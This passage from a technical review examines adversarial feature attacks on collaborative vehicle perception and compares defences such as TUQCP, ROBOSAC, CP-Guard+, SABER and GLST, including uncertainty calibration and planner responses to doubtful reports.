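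The ego vehicle could also ignore the other agents and use only its own sensors. The Double-M paper reports an AP of 46.5 for a single unattacked vehicle on V2X-Sim, almost the same as TUQCP's 47.7 under attack. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate papers whose DiscoNet baselines differ by about four points (66.6 and 70.8). Still, it suggests that a vehicle with TUQCP gains little from shared data when two of the six agents send false data. When none do, it gains about 8 points, while ordinary DiscoNet gains 20 or more.

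With only its own sensors, the ego vehicle could not see the hidden lane, so the two options are not equivalent even at equal AP. A useful comparison would count the objects that only collaborators can see, because AP combines them with objects the ego vehicle can see itself.

### Training against a larger attack

Huang and colleagues also varied the size limit. At a limit of 0.9, DiscoNet with TUQCP had an AP of 17.7 both with and without an attack. Since removing the attack made no difference, the low accuracy must come from the training. The detector resists the attack in that its output doesn't get worse, but it is less accurate than the undefended detector is under the standard attack (25.3).

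The training probably damaged the network's use of the ego vehicle's own data as well as its use of what other agents send. If it had only learned to ignore other agents, its accuracy should have stayed close to that of a single vehicle, about 46.5 on the Double-M figures, but it fell far below that.

This could happen, for example, in a simplified detector with one feature value that is 0.8 where there is a car and 0 where the road is empty.

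| Size limit | Lowest value an attacker can give a car | Highest value an attacker can give empty road | Can a threshold separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Yes, easily |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | No, each can look exactly like the other |

With an attack limit of up to 0.4, adversarial training can find a threshold that no attack crosses. Above that limit, some values could come from either a car or an empty road, and the training data contain examples of both. A network that reports a car for these values will report nonexistent cars in unattacked data, while one that doesn't will miss some real cars. At a limit of 0.9, this feature gives no reliable information under attack.

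Real detectors have thousands of values and several senders, only some of them dishonest, so this example doesn't show where they would break. It does suggest why Tu and colleagues' detector lost almost nothing with a limit of 0.1, while TUQCP's lost 16 points with a limit of 0.5. Other differences could also contribute. TUQCP used 25 steps where Tu and colleagues used one, and V2X-Sim has 8,000 training frames (80 scenes of 100), compared with their 46,796. Neither study varied all of these factors in the same detector, so their separate effects are unknown.

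The junction is the hardest case for this kind of training. The second car's false features can be identical to an honest message about an empty lane, so the network could avoid the miss only by reporting a car whenever it receives such a message, even when the lane is empty.

A developer also has to guess in advance how much an attacker will change the features. Wang and colleagues let HetPoison scale its changes to the ego vehicle's feature values. Using values from five frames earlier weakened the attack, but raised AP by at most 1.6 points. An attacker can therefore match the scale of the victim's features during a drive, while a detector trained against changes of up to 0.5 keeps the tolerance it learned in training.

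### Why does a variance output improve accuracy?

Adding only the variance output raised DiscoNet's AP under attack from 25.3 to 40.9. This 15.6-point increase is 70% of TUQCP's total gain, and it required no training on attacked data. It is the best evidence for Huang and colleagues' view that estimating uncertainty can itself make a detector more robust.

The cause of the gain is less clear. AP doesn't use the predicted variances, so the gain must come from a change in the boxes or the class scores. Better accuracy on honest data doesn't seem to explain it, because direct modelling left DiscoNet's AP on such data almost unchanged in the Double-M tests.

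One possible cause is that direct modelling gives less weight to boxes with a large *σ*. Training then concentrates on boxes that the data determine well, and the shared layers may rely more on features that are harder to disturb. Another possibility is that the additional loss changes the network's gradients and makes PGD worse at finding damaging perturbations that still exist. Ledda and colleagues encountered this problem in an image classifier, where an attack seemed weak because its gradients were unreliable.

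Two tests could distinguish these explanations. A longer search from several random starting points would show whether the 25-step attack had found nearly the worst change. A transfer attack would be computed on an ordinary DiscoNet and applied to the one with a variance output, so it wouldn't depend on the second network's gradients. If it did more damage than the direct attack, the direct attack must have been failing for technical reasons.

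Huang and colleagues also credit the conformal step with part of the gain in accuracy. Multiplying the spreads by *q* doesn't change a box's position, class or confidence, so it can't change the AP of a finished detector. The versions with and without the conformal step must therefore have differed in their training. Their algorithm computes *q* inside the training loop, before each update, so it may have affected the update. Ordinary variation between training runs could also produce a difference.

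Some of TUQCP's apparent robustness is to an attack that barely lowers AP to begin with. Huang and colleagues saw this small effect when they ran PGD on the loss for box position instead of the loss for class. Position attacks can still be harmful, because AP can count a box as correct even after a shift like PosePert's.

### Do the stated spreads match the errors?

With TUQCP, the predicted spreads were still far too narrow, and the NLL was about 467. If the log term is small, the squared error averages about 2 × 467 = 934 times the squared spread, so errors were about √934 ≈ 31 times the predicted spread. Under a Gaussian, nearly all errors would be less than three times the spread.

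If the box for a 4.5 m car is 1.5 m too far forward, the most that the matching threshold allows, an error of 31 spreads implies a stated spread of about 5 cm. A planner that adds a margin of two spreads would then leave about 10 cm for a 1.5 m error.

NLL averages the squared ratio, so a few extreme boxes can dominate it. It would also be 467 if 99% of the coordinates had suitable spreads and the other 1% had errors of about 300 spreads. A planner could then use most of the spreads, but the uncertainty would be most misleading for the worst errors. Huang and colleagues don't report the distribution of errors across boxes or the coverage at a few interval widths, either of which would show which case applies.

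The attack isn't the main reason for the high NLL, since direct modelling had an NLL of 619 in the TUQCP tests even when no vehicle was dishonest. Reducing it from 619 to 467 is a small improvement, equivalent to the error falling from about 35 to 31 times the predicted spread.

The other papers on V2X-Sim report very different NLLs for honest data. The Double-M paper reports 10.0 for DiscoNet with direct modelling and 5.1 with Double-M. Su and colleagues' MOT-CUP paper reports 193 to 1,801 for direct modelling, depending on the detector and which of two trackers' box formats it used.

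Box format can't easily explain the gap between TUQCP and Double-M, because both describe a box by its corners. Double-M adds the NLL of a corner's two coordinates, while TUQCP's training loss averages over single coordinates. If TUQCP's reported NLL is also averaged this way, identical predictions would get a higher NLL under Double-M's method, so the real gap is wider than the reported one. The gap could come from the training, from how the researchers matched boxes, or from a few extreme cases.

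### A conformal step that changed little

In MOT-CUP, conformal calibration reduced DiscoNet's NLL from 222 to 26 on V2X-Sim data with no attack. Multiplying every spread by *q* divides the NLL by roughly *q*² when the squared-error term dominates, so *q* must have been about 2.9. The NLL fell further, to 0.95, after the tracker combined the rescaled detections over time.

In TUQCP, the conformal step reduced the NLL by only about 5%, which implies that *q* was about 1.03 if the two versions were otherwise alike. The step takes *q* from the validation frames, so a value this close to 1 means that, at the chosen error rate, nearly all errors on those frames were no larger than the stated spread. The errors on the test frames were many times larger.

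One possible reason is that the detector also learned from the validation frames, since Huang and colleagues write the training algorithm's final update as a minimisation over the training and validation frames together. If so, its errors on the validation frames would be unusually small, and *q* would be too small for new frames. Su and colleagues state in the MOT-CUP paper that the model must not be trained on the calibration data. Without this separation, conformal prediction loses its guarantee, even when no vehicle is malicious.

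The formula may be loose notation, and the program may have kept the sets separate. An error rate different from MOT-CUP's could also produce a smaller factor. Published code would settle the question. The abstracts of the Double-M and MOT-CUP papers link to code, but the abstract of the TUQCP preprint, which Huang and colleagues posted on 4 February 2025, does not.

The validation frames used for calibration also differ from the test frames. As written, the algorithm runs PGD on the training frames but leaves the validation frames unaltered, so the factor *q* reflects errors on unattacked data, while the test frames contain two attackers. Huang and colleagues describe conformal guarantees as free of assumptions about the distribution or the model, but the guarantees don't apply here because the attack removes exchangeability. Attacking the validation frames in the same way would have been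 a simple improvement.

### A better NLL without a better ranking

Even a large fall in NLL would not prove that training under attack produces a credibility signal. Suppose 60% of matched boxes have an error of 0.2 m and an attack gives the other 40% an error of 1 m. The table compares three variance outputs for this case. AUROC here is the chance that an attacked box has a higher spread than an unattacked one.

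| Variance output | Spread on honest boxes | Spread on attacked boxes | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on honest data | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 4.61 | 0.5 |
| Trained under attack, can't tell the boxes apart | 0.65 m | 0.65 m | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Trained under attack, can tell the boxes apart | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 0.45 | 1.0 |

If an uncertainty output can't distinguish attacked features from clean ones, it gets the best NLL by giving every box the same uncertainty, 0.65 m, which is the root mean square of all the errors. This achieves 87% of the possible improvement in NLL, even though the uncertainty doesn't indicate which boxes are wrong.

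Such an output still has some use, because a margin of two spreads is now 1.3 m, which covers the attacked error of 1 m. But the planner has to keep that margin around every car, including the 60% of boxes for which 0.4 m would be enough. It can't single out the false report to check it against other evidence.

The wider spread also matches the actual error only if attacks are as common on the road as in training. If 1% of boxes were under attack, the root mean square error would be 0.22 m, and a stated spread of 0.65 m would be almost three times too wide. TUQCP draws the number of attackers from 0 to *N* − 1. If every number is equally likely and there are six agents, five out of six training frames contain an attack, with 2.5 attackers per frame on average. Training on this many attacks helps the detector learn to resist them, but it is a poor estimate of how common attacks will be on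 the road.

The main question for the uncertainty is therefore whether the network can distinguish attacked features from unattacked ones, and the TUQCP experiments don't test this. The conformal step rescales every spread for a given coordinate equally, so any improvement in the ranking has to come from the trained variance output. An AUROC for attacked and unattacked frames would have measured the network's ability to separate them directly.

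Invented cars remain a particular weakness. Adversarial training teaches the network to lower their class scores, but it still doesn't train the variance output on their boxes.

### Attacks that differ from the training attack

Huang and colleagues write that earlier defences, including adversarial training, often struggle with unseen attacks. But their own training and test attacks all use PGD, on the classification loss in training and on a detection loss in testing. The tests therefore measure how well the detector resists attacks much like the one it was trained on.

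PosePert is designed to move one car's box while keeping the confidence high, whereas the training attack is designed to disrupt class scores across the map. Zhang and colleagues report that PosePert affects less than 0.04% of the feature map. Even if each of PosePert's changes were within TUQCP's limit of 0.5, a search for the greatest classification loss would be unlikely to produce them, so the detector might never train on such an example.

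Pretend Benign also leaves most detections intact and concentrates on places where the ego vehicle has little evidence. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) trains an attack to get past defences. The targeted version of this attack confines its changes to squares of 5 by 5 m. The defences the paper names in its tests include CAD, ROBOSAC, CP-Guard and GCP, but not TUQCP, so we can't tell from these results whether TUQCP would resist a localised attack that adapts to the defence.

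No test attack in the TUQCP paper targets the variance output, and training against attacks on the classification loss does not train the network to keep *σ* stable when the variance is attacked. In the image experiments by Galil and El-Yaniv, adversarial training aimed at correct labels gave no useful protection against the larger attack on confidence.

Developers could also train the network against attacks on the variance. In some frames, PGD would try to shrink the spreads of badly placed boxes and widen those of well-placed ones, and the variance loss would then penalise the mismatch between spread and error. This would only require a different objective in step 2 of TUQCP's existing procedure. It would not remove the overlap problem, though, because if false features can look exactly like genuine features for a clearly visible car, the network must assign both the same spread.

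## Can agreement between vehicles show which outputs to trust?

Another vehicle with a view of the same place can sometimes expose false features that the detector's uncertainty can't distinguish from genuine ones. If two honest vehicles see empty road where a third reports a car, their observations are evidence against the report, however convincing its features are. Several defences use such agreement to score the sender, the object or both.

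### Honest help looks like disagreement

A collaborator is useful because it sees what the ego vehicle can't. For example, the ego vehicle might detect eight objects with its own sensors, while a collaborator can see four more, including an oncoming car. An honest report of that hidden car conflicts with the ego vehicle's own detections just as a report of an invented car does. Yu and colleagues measure agreement between two lists of boxes by their Jaccard similarity, the number of objects in both lists divided by the number of distinct objects across the two.

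| What the collaborator does | Objects after merging | Similarity to the ego vehicle's own list |
|---|---|---|
| Reports all four hidden objects | 12 | 0.67 |
| Leaves out the oncoming car | 11 | 0.73 |
| Reports all four and invents a fifth | 13 | 0.62 |

The sender that omits the oncoming car agrees with the ego vehicle better than the honest sender does. The invented car lowers agreement, but only as much as one more real car that the ego vehicle can't see. Comparing whole object lists can therefore expose a sender that misreports many objects, but can hardly expose one that lies about a single object.

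### Testing senders against the ego vehicle

*Among Us* proposes ROBOSAC, which tests groups of senders. The ego vehicle runs the detector on its own data, then draws a random group of senders and compares the merged detections with its own. If they agree well enough, it uses that group. Otherwise it draws another, and if it runs out of attempts, it relies on its own sensors.

Finding an honest group can take many draws. If two of five vehicles are dishonest, only one of the ten possible groups of three contains no attacker. In a test with that share of attackers, Yu and colleagues counted an average of 10.4 checks per frame for ROBOSAC, and as many as 39. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) object in *CP-uniGuard* that ROBOSAC also needs to know in advance how likely vehicles are to be malicious. Their sampling method, PASAC, doesn't need this and averaged 6.6 checks in the same test.

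A single false object barely affects the comparison. When Liu and colleagues attacked one object per scene, ROBOSAC rejected the attacker in 1.6% to 4.8% of cases, depending on the attack, about as often as it rejected honest vehicles.

MADE tests each sender separately, using two measures of how well the sender fits with the ego vehicle. One compares the ego vehicle's own predictions with those it gets by collaborating. The other is a reconstruction loss, which measures how poorly a network reproduces its input and usually grows when the input is unlike the training data. MADE turns each measure into a conformal p-value by comparing it with *n* calibration scores from honest senders:

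*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (*n* + 1).

If three of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, *p* is 0.04. If honest senders on the road are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, an honest sender gets a *p* of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Testing five honest senders independently at that threshold would still give a 23% chance of at least one false accusation per frame, so MADE applies a multiple-testing procedure to the p-values.

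An attack that breaks conformal coverage does not necessarily break this guarantee, which covers only honest senders. The attack leaves their scores unchanged as long as each score depends only on that sender's data and the ego vehicle's. The guarantee limits false accusations but does not ensure that the test will catch an attacker. It can also fail without any attack if the vehicle drives in weather or on streets unlike those in the calibration data.

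### Comparing features instead of detections

ROBOSAC and MADE have to produce several sets of detections per frame to test the senders. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by testing the features directly. The ego vehicle aligns the two vehicles' feature maps and subtracts the sender's map from its own, and a classifier labels the difference honest or malicious. Hu, Tao and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on 42,200 labelled examples, which they made from V2X-Sim by applying four gradient-based attacks and random noise. An extra term in the training loss groups honest differences together and keeps malicious ones apart.

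CP-Guard+ processed a median of 70 frames per second, compared with 57 for MADE and 21 for ROBOSAC. With one attacker, a limit of 0.25 on each feature change and an IoU threshold of 0.5, it also gave the highest AP:

| Defence | AP, averaged over three attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2 |
| ROBOSAC | 62.2 |
| MADE | 65.3 |
| CP-Guard+ | 71.9 |
| No attack | 79.9 |

When the IoU threshold rises to 0.7, CP-Guard+'s reported lead over MADE grows from about 7 points to 24, but this comparison is doubtful. ROBOSAC and MADE lose about 20 points at the higher threshold, while CP-Guard+ and the unattacked detector lose about two. In tests by Yu and colleagues on the same dataset, ROBOSAC lost only 1 to 6 points. The two older defences, ROBOSAC and MADE, may have run with a different detector.

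The classifier detects strong attacks more easily than weak ones. At the 0.25 limit, it caught 97.4% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 0.09% of honest ones. At a limit of 0.1, it caught 82.1% of malicious messages overall but only 56.8% of those altered by a single gradient step. That rate fell to 28.6% when Hu and colleagues left the single-step attack out of the training data. Their table for unseen attacks at the 0.25 limit repeats the ordinary results row by row, so it can't be used to judge how well the classifier detects unseen attacks of that size. They did not test attackers who know about the classifier and try to evade it.

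Hu and colleagues' subtraction also assumes that the features of two honest vehicles differ by close to zero, which fits poorly with hidden objects. At the junction, an honest second car's features differ from the ego vehicle's in the hidden lane, because only the second car has laser returns from the oncoming vehicle. A false message that the lane is empty could produce a smaller difference than an honest one.

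*The Latent Guardian* (2026) introduces Cerberus, which looks for conflicts in the feature maps' topological structure, semantic direction and energy distribution. Its abstract reports an attack success rate as low as 0.05%, which is a best case, and a recovery in AP to 0.88. A false message that a lane is empty is again the hard test, because the ego vehicle's own features may not reveal any conflict with it.

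### A defence without a trusted vehicle

The defences above use the ego vehicle's own data as a reference. Yu and colleagues, who don't assume that these data are sound, instead compare each frame with the previous one. In their measurements, the detections in successive frames had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 without an attack and rarely more than 0.3 under attack. Their method, PRBI, works as follows:

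1. Split all the vehicles, including the ego vehicle, into two groups.
2. Merge the features within each group, run the detector, and compare the result with the last accepted frame.
3. Give every vehicle in a group that passes a credit. A vehicle that never belongs to a passing group becomes a suspect.
4. Estimate the number of attackers from the share of checks that pass, and repeat with new groups until the estimate settles.

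If vehicles join groups at random and there are *k* attackers, the probability that a group contains none of them is about 2⁻ᵏ. If a share *η* of the checks pass, the estimated number of attackers is therefore log₂(1/*η*). For example, if a quarter of the checks pass, the estimate is two. PRBI combines this number with a Bayesian estimate of each vehicle's honesty and excludes the vehicles with the lowest honesty estimates.

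In tests with five vehicles, PRBI averaged 2.5 checks per frame and identified every attacker, even when four of the five vehicles were malicious. In one setting, it also misjudged 6% of honest vehicles. The estimate settled within about two to four frames on average, but larger groups took much longer. Groups of 15 vehicles took about 100 frames, and groups of 20 took up to 500, or 50 seconds at ten frames a second.

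The abstract gives the restored precision as 79.4% to 86.9% "of pre-attack levels", but the results tables show that these figures are the share of the lost AP that PRBI recovered with V2VNet, averaged over two IoU thresholds. Under a PGD attack, for example, PRBI raised AP at the 0.5 threshold from 17.0 to 68.9. AP was 80.7 without an attack and 56.4 for a single vehicle working alone. The ego vehicle therefore still gained about 12.6 points from sharing, roughly half of what it would have gained if all the vehicles had been honest.

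PRBI doesn't rely on a trusted vehicle, but it assumes that the first frame is correct. If the second car at the junction sends false data from the start, the false scene becomes the reference. The method also works only if the attack changes many detections. If one of twelve cars disappears and nothing else changes, the similarity to the previous frame is 11/12, or 0.92, which is above the normal average.

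### How correct reports dilute the evidence of a lie

MATE, by Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), collects evidence over many frames. It uses each vehicle's field of view to work out which objects the vehicle should be able to see, then compares them with the objects the vehicle reports. A missing box counts against a vehicle only if the vehicle could have seen the object. This partly solves the problem of honest collaborators seeming to contradict the ego vehicle when they report a car it can't see. MATE keeps a trust score for each vehicle and each tracked object, and uses the vehicle scores to update the object scores and vice versa.

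The vehicle's score combines evidence about all its objects, which creates a weakness that Liu and colleagues call evidence dilution. In a simplified model, a Beta distribution describes a sender's unknown reliability with two numbers, *α* for confirmed reports and *β* for contradicted ones. Its mean, *α* / (*α* + *β*), is the trust score. Both numbers start at 1, and each report adds 1 to one of them. For example, a sender might cover 20 objects in each frame, report 19 correctly and hide one that other vehicles can see.

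| Frames | One score for all objects | Score for a correctly reported object | Score for the hidden object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

After ten frames, the combined score is based on 190 confirmed reports and 10 contradictions, so the sender looks highly reliable. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the combined score approaches 0.95, the share of correct reports. The separate score for the hidden object, however, falls with every frame.

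A harsher penalty for contradictions doesn't solve this either, because honest vehicles make mistakes too. When Liu and colleagues quadrupled MATE's penalty, it caught 36% of the vehicles that invented one object, up from 11%, but it also flagged 32% of honest vehicles, up from 10%.

### Separate scores in SABER

SABER keeps MATE's overall score and adds a score for each suspicious combination of sender and object. For each new frame, it works as follows:

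1. Update the sender's overall score with MATE.
2. For each object near at least one vehicle, add to a running total when the sender omits an object it should see or reports one that matches nothing, and subtract from it otherwise. The total can't fall below zero. When it crosses a threshold, the pair gets its own score.
3. From the other vehicles' reports alone, estimate the probability *q* that the object exists.
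4. Compute how well the sender's report fits this estimate. The fit is *v* = *q* if the sender reports the object and *v* = 1 − *q* if it omits it.
5. Weight the evidence by *w* = *λ*|2*q* − 1|, where *λ* is a fixed multiplier, and add it to the pair's own *α* and *β*.
6. Set the sender's trust to the lowest of its overall score and its pair scores, and flag the sender if the result is below 0.1.

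The running total separates lasting contradictions from brief ones. Suppose an honest sender makes such an error in 10% of frames, and SABER is set to detect a rate of 50%. Each error then adds log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, and each correct frame subtracts 0.59. With a threshold of 4, three errors in a row give the pair its own score. SABER also stores the contradictions from this waiting period and counts them when the separate score begins, so the score can drop at once.

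For a poor fit, SABER adds *wνv*/(*ν* + 1) to *α* and *wν*²(1 − *v*)/(*ν* + 1) to *β*, where *ν* sets how much more contradictions count than confirmations. The next table uses illustrative values (*λ* = 2 and *ν* = 3, with *α* starting at 0.9 and *β* at 0.1) and leaves out the gradual forgetting of old evidence. The sender hides a car in every frame, and the columns differ in how sure the other vehicles are that the car exists.

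| Contradicted frames | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

With strong support from others, the lying vehicle's score falls below 0.1 after four frames. With weak support, each frame also adds some positive evidence, which keeps the score from falling below 0.18. If the others have no information, *q* stays at 0.5, the weight is zero and the score doesn't change. The others have no information at the junction, so if the second car hides the oncoming vehicle from the beginning, nobody reports it and SABER has no object to assess.

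### What SABER gained over MATE

Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 cases from OPV2V scenes with three to five vehicles. After ten honest frames, one vehicle hid or invented an object for the next ten. In the table, AUROC is the probability that the attacker gets a lower trust score than a randomly chosen honest vehicle. It doesn't measure how well the scores separate wrong boxes from right ones. The attack on intermediate fusion is from Zhang and colleagues (2023).

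| Fusion and attack | MATE: attackers flagged | MATE: honest flagged | MATE: AUROC | SABER: attackers flagged | SABER: honest flagged | SABER: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, hidden object | 97.2% | 14.5% | 0.939 | 90.3% | 3.5% | 0.984 |
| Late, invented object | 11.4% | 10.1% | 0.531 | 100% | 5.6% | 0.958 |
| Intermediate, hidden object | 94.7% | 26.0% | 0.872 | 85.9% | 1.3% | 0.963 |
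| Intermediate, invented object | 34.3% | 20.7% | 0.629 | 87.6% | 1.4% | 0.966 |

SABER's largest gain in AUROC over MATE, 0.427, was for invented objects in late fusion, where MATE did little better than chance. For hidden objects in late fusion, the gain was only 0.045, and MATE flagged more of the attackers than SABER did. MATE's main problem there was false alarms. Before any attack began, it flagged 22% to 28% of honest vehicles, while SABER flagged at most 1.5%.

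MATE handles invented objects poorly because the attacker's own reports raise its estimate of how likely the object is to exist. SABER leaves those reports out, which may matter more than its use of separate scores. With one shared score, SABER caught 69% of vehicles that hid an object in late fusion and 75% of those that invented one. When it let the assessed sender contribute to *q*, those rates fell to 6% and 0%. Part of the drop comes from a change in the scale of the scores, which makes the threshold of 0.1 too strict. But when the researchers chose a new threshold for each version so that it caught at least 90% of attackers, both versions flagged more honest vehicles than the full method.

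LUCIA, a defence from the same paper as the SOMBRA attack, detected SOMBRA better than SABER did. It gives less weight to senders whose features differ from the others', and SOMBRA changes the whole feature map. LUCIA's AUROC for separating SOMBRA attackers from honest vehicles was 0.993, compared with 0.965 for SABER. Against the two removal attacks that change only a small area, LUCIA's AUROC was about 0.52 to 0.53.

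### Lies that SABER excludes or misses

The tests assume a single attacker and do not cover a sender that falsely claims an object is outside its view. Liu and colleagues regard such a claim as withholding information rather than supplying a false observation. The second car at the junction could hide the oncoming vehicle by claiming that it can't see that part of the lane. This would do less harm than claiming the lane is empty, as long as the planner treats a lane that no vehicle reports seeing as unknown.

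A short attack can end before there is enough evidence to flag the attacker. In late fusion, SABER flagged only 1.2% of vehicles that invented an object for five frames, compared with 27% after seven frames and 100% after ten. The AUROC after five frames was 0.948, so attackers usually scored lower than honest vehicles, but rarely low enough to cross the fixed threshold. An attacker can also switch targets, which spreads the contradictions over several pairs.

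The test cases also guaranteed that vehicles were well placed to observe the relevant locations. At least two honest vehicles could see the location of every invented object, and every hidden object was within 40 m of some vehicle, which excluded cases such as an oncoming car 70 m from the junction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when only one honest vehicle can see the location, two reports contradict each other and SABER may have no good basis for choosing between them.

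SABER also checks whether an object exists but not exactly where it is. It treats two boxes as the same object if their IoU is at least 0.3. The 2 m shift in the earlier example leaves an IoU of 0.38, so SABER would count the shifted report as confirmation. PosePert's smaller shifts fall well inside this tolerance.

### When several attackers agree with one another

Agreement becomes misleading when several vehicles are dishonest. Suppose a defence scores each vehicle by the average distance between its features and the other vehicles' features. Three honest vehicles send the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for one feature, and every attacker sends 2.0.

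| Attackers | Average distance for the honest vehicle sending 1.0 | Average distance for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

With three attackers, each attacker looks more typical than the honest vehicle. He et al. call this pseudo-consensus, or false consensus. LUCIA uses distances between features in this way to score trust. Under the Pretend Benign attack with two attackers, its average trust scores were 0.68 for honest vehicles and 0.62 for attackers, too close to tell them apart.

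Their own defence, GLST, combines three scores. The first is a distance score like the one in the table. The second compares features only in regions where the ego vehicle is uncertain but its features are strong, because stealthy attacks tend to concentrate there. It uses three spatial scales and gives extra weight to the largest differences, so that averaging doesn't hide a small false patch. The third measures how closely the pattern of a sender's features in those regions resembles the ego vehicle's. A weighted sum of the three scores, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, determines how much each sender contributes to the merged features.

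The table shows AP at an IoU threshold of 0.3 on OPV2V, under the Pretend Benign attack.

| Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

LUCIA was slightly better against one attacker but failed against two. GLST still reached 0.69 against four attackers, which were a majority because OPV2V frames contain at most seven vehicles. Under PGD with four attackers, GLST reached 0.72, no better than ROBOSAC's 0.73.

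GLST can withstand a dishonest majority because it assumes that the ego vehicle is honest and uses its features as an anchor. But a defence can score well by discarding all shared data, and He and colleagues give no result for the ego vehicle working alone, so the 0.69 doesn't show how much useful shared data GLST kept. The attackers also worked independently. If they coordinated, they could make their features agree more closely. This might make the second score less reliable, because with more than three vehicles its reference is an average weighted by the first score.

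GLST also gives little protection to a lane hidden behind a lorry, because its closer checks cover places where the ego vehicle's own features are strong, and the hidden lane produces hardly any features. Even if the checks did cover that lane, an honest sender reporting a car there would differ more from the ego vehicle than a malicious sender reporting no car.

### Agreement compared with box uncertainty

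Unlike a variance computed from merged features, a low trust score can identify the vehicle that sent a false report, but it doesn't measure how far any particular bounding box is from the truth.

| Method | Evidence | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box uncertainty | Errors on similar features in training | One frame, and training errors like those on the road | False features that look clear, hidden objects |
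| ROBOSAC | Merged boxes against the ego vehicle's own | A trusted ego vehicle, an estimate of how many vehicles lie | One false object among many |
| MADE | Each sender against the ego vehicle | A trusted ego vehicle, honest calibration data | Attackers whose scores look ordinary |
| CP-Guard+ | Differences between feature maps | A trusted ego vehicle, examples of attacks | Weak or unfamiliar attacks |
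| PRBI | This frame against the last accepted one | A correct first frame, time for the estimate to settle | Lies from the start or about one object |
| SABER | Each sender's reports on each object against other vehicles' | Several frames, preferably two or more honest witnesses | Brief lies, shifted boxes |
| GLST | Features against the ego vehicle's and the group's | A trusted ego vehicle | False data where the ego vehicle sees nothing |

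Some of these methods do not need an honest majority. PRBI instead assumes that an earlier frame is correct, and GLST assumes that the ego vehicle is honest. SABER depends more on the honesty of the vehicles that can see a given place, because two dishonest vehicles could outvote one honest one.

None of these methods uses both agreement between vehicles and the estimated variance of a box, but two use a related kind of uncertainty. GLST uses the ego vehicle's uncertainty about object classes to choose where to compare features. SABER gives a contradiction less weight when the other vehicles' uncertainty about whether the object exists is high.

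Box uncertainty could show whether a difference in position is suspicious. If two vehicles place the same car at *x*₁ and *x*₂ with standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, and their errors are independent, the size of the disagreement is

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²).

For a difference of 2 m, *z* is 4.7 if both standard deviations are 0.3 m, which is strong evidence that something is wrong. If both are 1.5 m, *z* is only 0.9, which is ordinary for a distant car. This test could catch the 2 m shift that SABER's matching rule accepts.

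This check would work only if the sender could not choose its own *σ*. By stating 2 m instead of 0.3 m, an attacker could reduce *z* from 4.7 to 1.0 and make the false position look like an honest measurement error. The ego vehicle could limit this by capping each stated *σ* at the value honest vehicles usually give for an object at the same distance with the same number of laser returns. A cap would be harder to set in intermediate fusion, where the ego vehicle would have to compute *σ* from the sender's features, which the attacker also controls.

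## What should the vehicle do with a low-credibility output?

When a detection or its sender has low credibility, the vehicle can drop the sender, rely on its own sensors, keep a wider margin around the object, slow down, or look for another view. The best choice depends on what the doubtful data show. Reacting to a car that isn't there usually causes a delay, but treating an occupied lane as empty can cause a collision.

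### What each response costs

| Response | Doubtful report of a car | Doubtful report of an empty lane | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the sender | Removes the car, real or not | Leaves the lane unknown | Loses the sender's correct reports |
| Use own sensors only | Removes the car, real or not | Leaves the lane unknown | Loses every sender's reports |
| Widen the margin | Keeps the car, with more space around it | No effect, as there is no box | Blocks some safe paths |
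| Slow down | Leaves more time to check | Leaves more time to check | Delay, and a risk from traffic behind |
| Get another view | Can confirm or refute the car | Can confirm or refute the claim | Needs time and an honest witness |

In late fusion, the ego vehicle can ignore one object the sender reported and keep the rest. In intermediate fusion, it has to remove some or all of the sender's feature map and run the detector again. Both options discard good data if the sender was honest, and Liu and colleagues warn that false alarms from a trust estimator like SABER could suppress useful observations on the road.

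Slowing down lets the vehicle depend less on what others report. A car travelling at 14 m/s that reacts in half a second and brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs about 40 m to stop. At 9.5 m/s it needs about 20 m. If its own sensors cover only the next 20 m, 9.5 m/s is therefore the highest speed at which it can stop in time without relying on other vehicles' reports. Driving 200 m at the lower speed takes about seven seconds longer.

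The ego vehicle can get another view from a third vehicle or a roadside camera, or by edging forward until it can see past the lorry. Edging forward is slow, but no sender can falsify what the vehicle's own sensors detect.

### Discarding a report doesn't empty the lane

If the ego vehicle deletes a doubtful report of the oncoming car, its planner may treat the hidden lane as empty when it is actually unobserved. In the earlier example with 600 vehicles an hour, a hidden 70 m stretch contains at least one vehicle 57% of the time.

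Suppose the ego vehicle estimates a 50% chance that the second car is dishonest. A dishonest sender would send the same message whatever is in the lane. An honest sender reports a car 95% of the time when one is there and 1% of the time when the lane is empty.

| Information about the lane | Probability that it is occupied |
|---|---|
| None, or a discarded report | 57% |
| Doubtful sender reports a car | 72% |
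| Honest sender reports a car | 99% |
| Doubtful sender reports an empty lane | 41% |
| Honest sender reports an empty lane | 6% |

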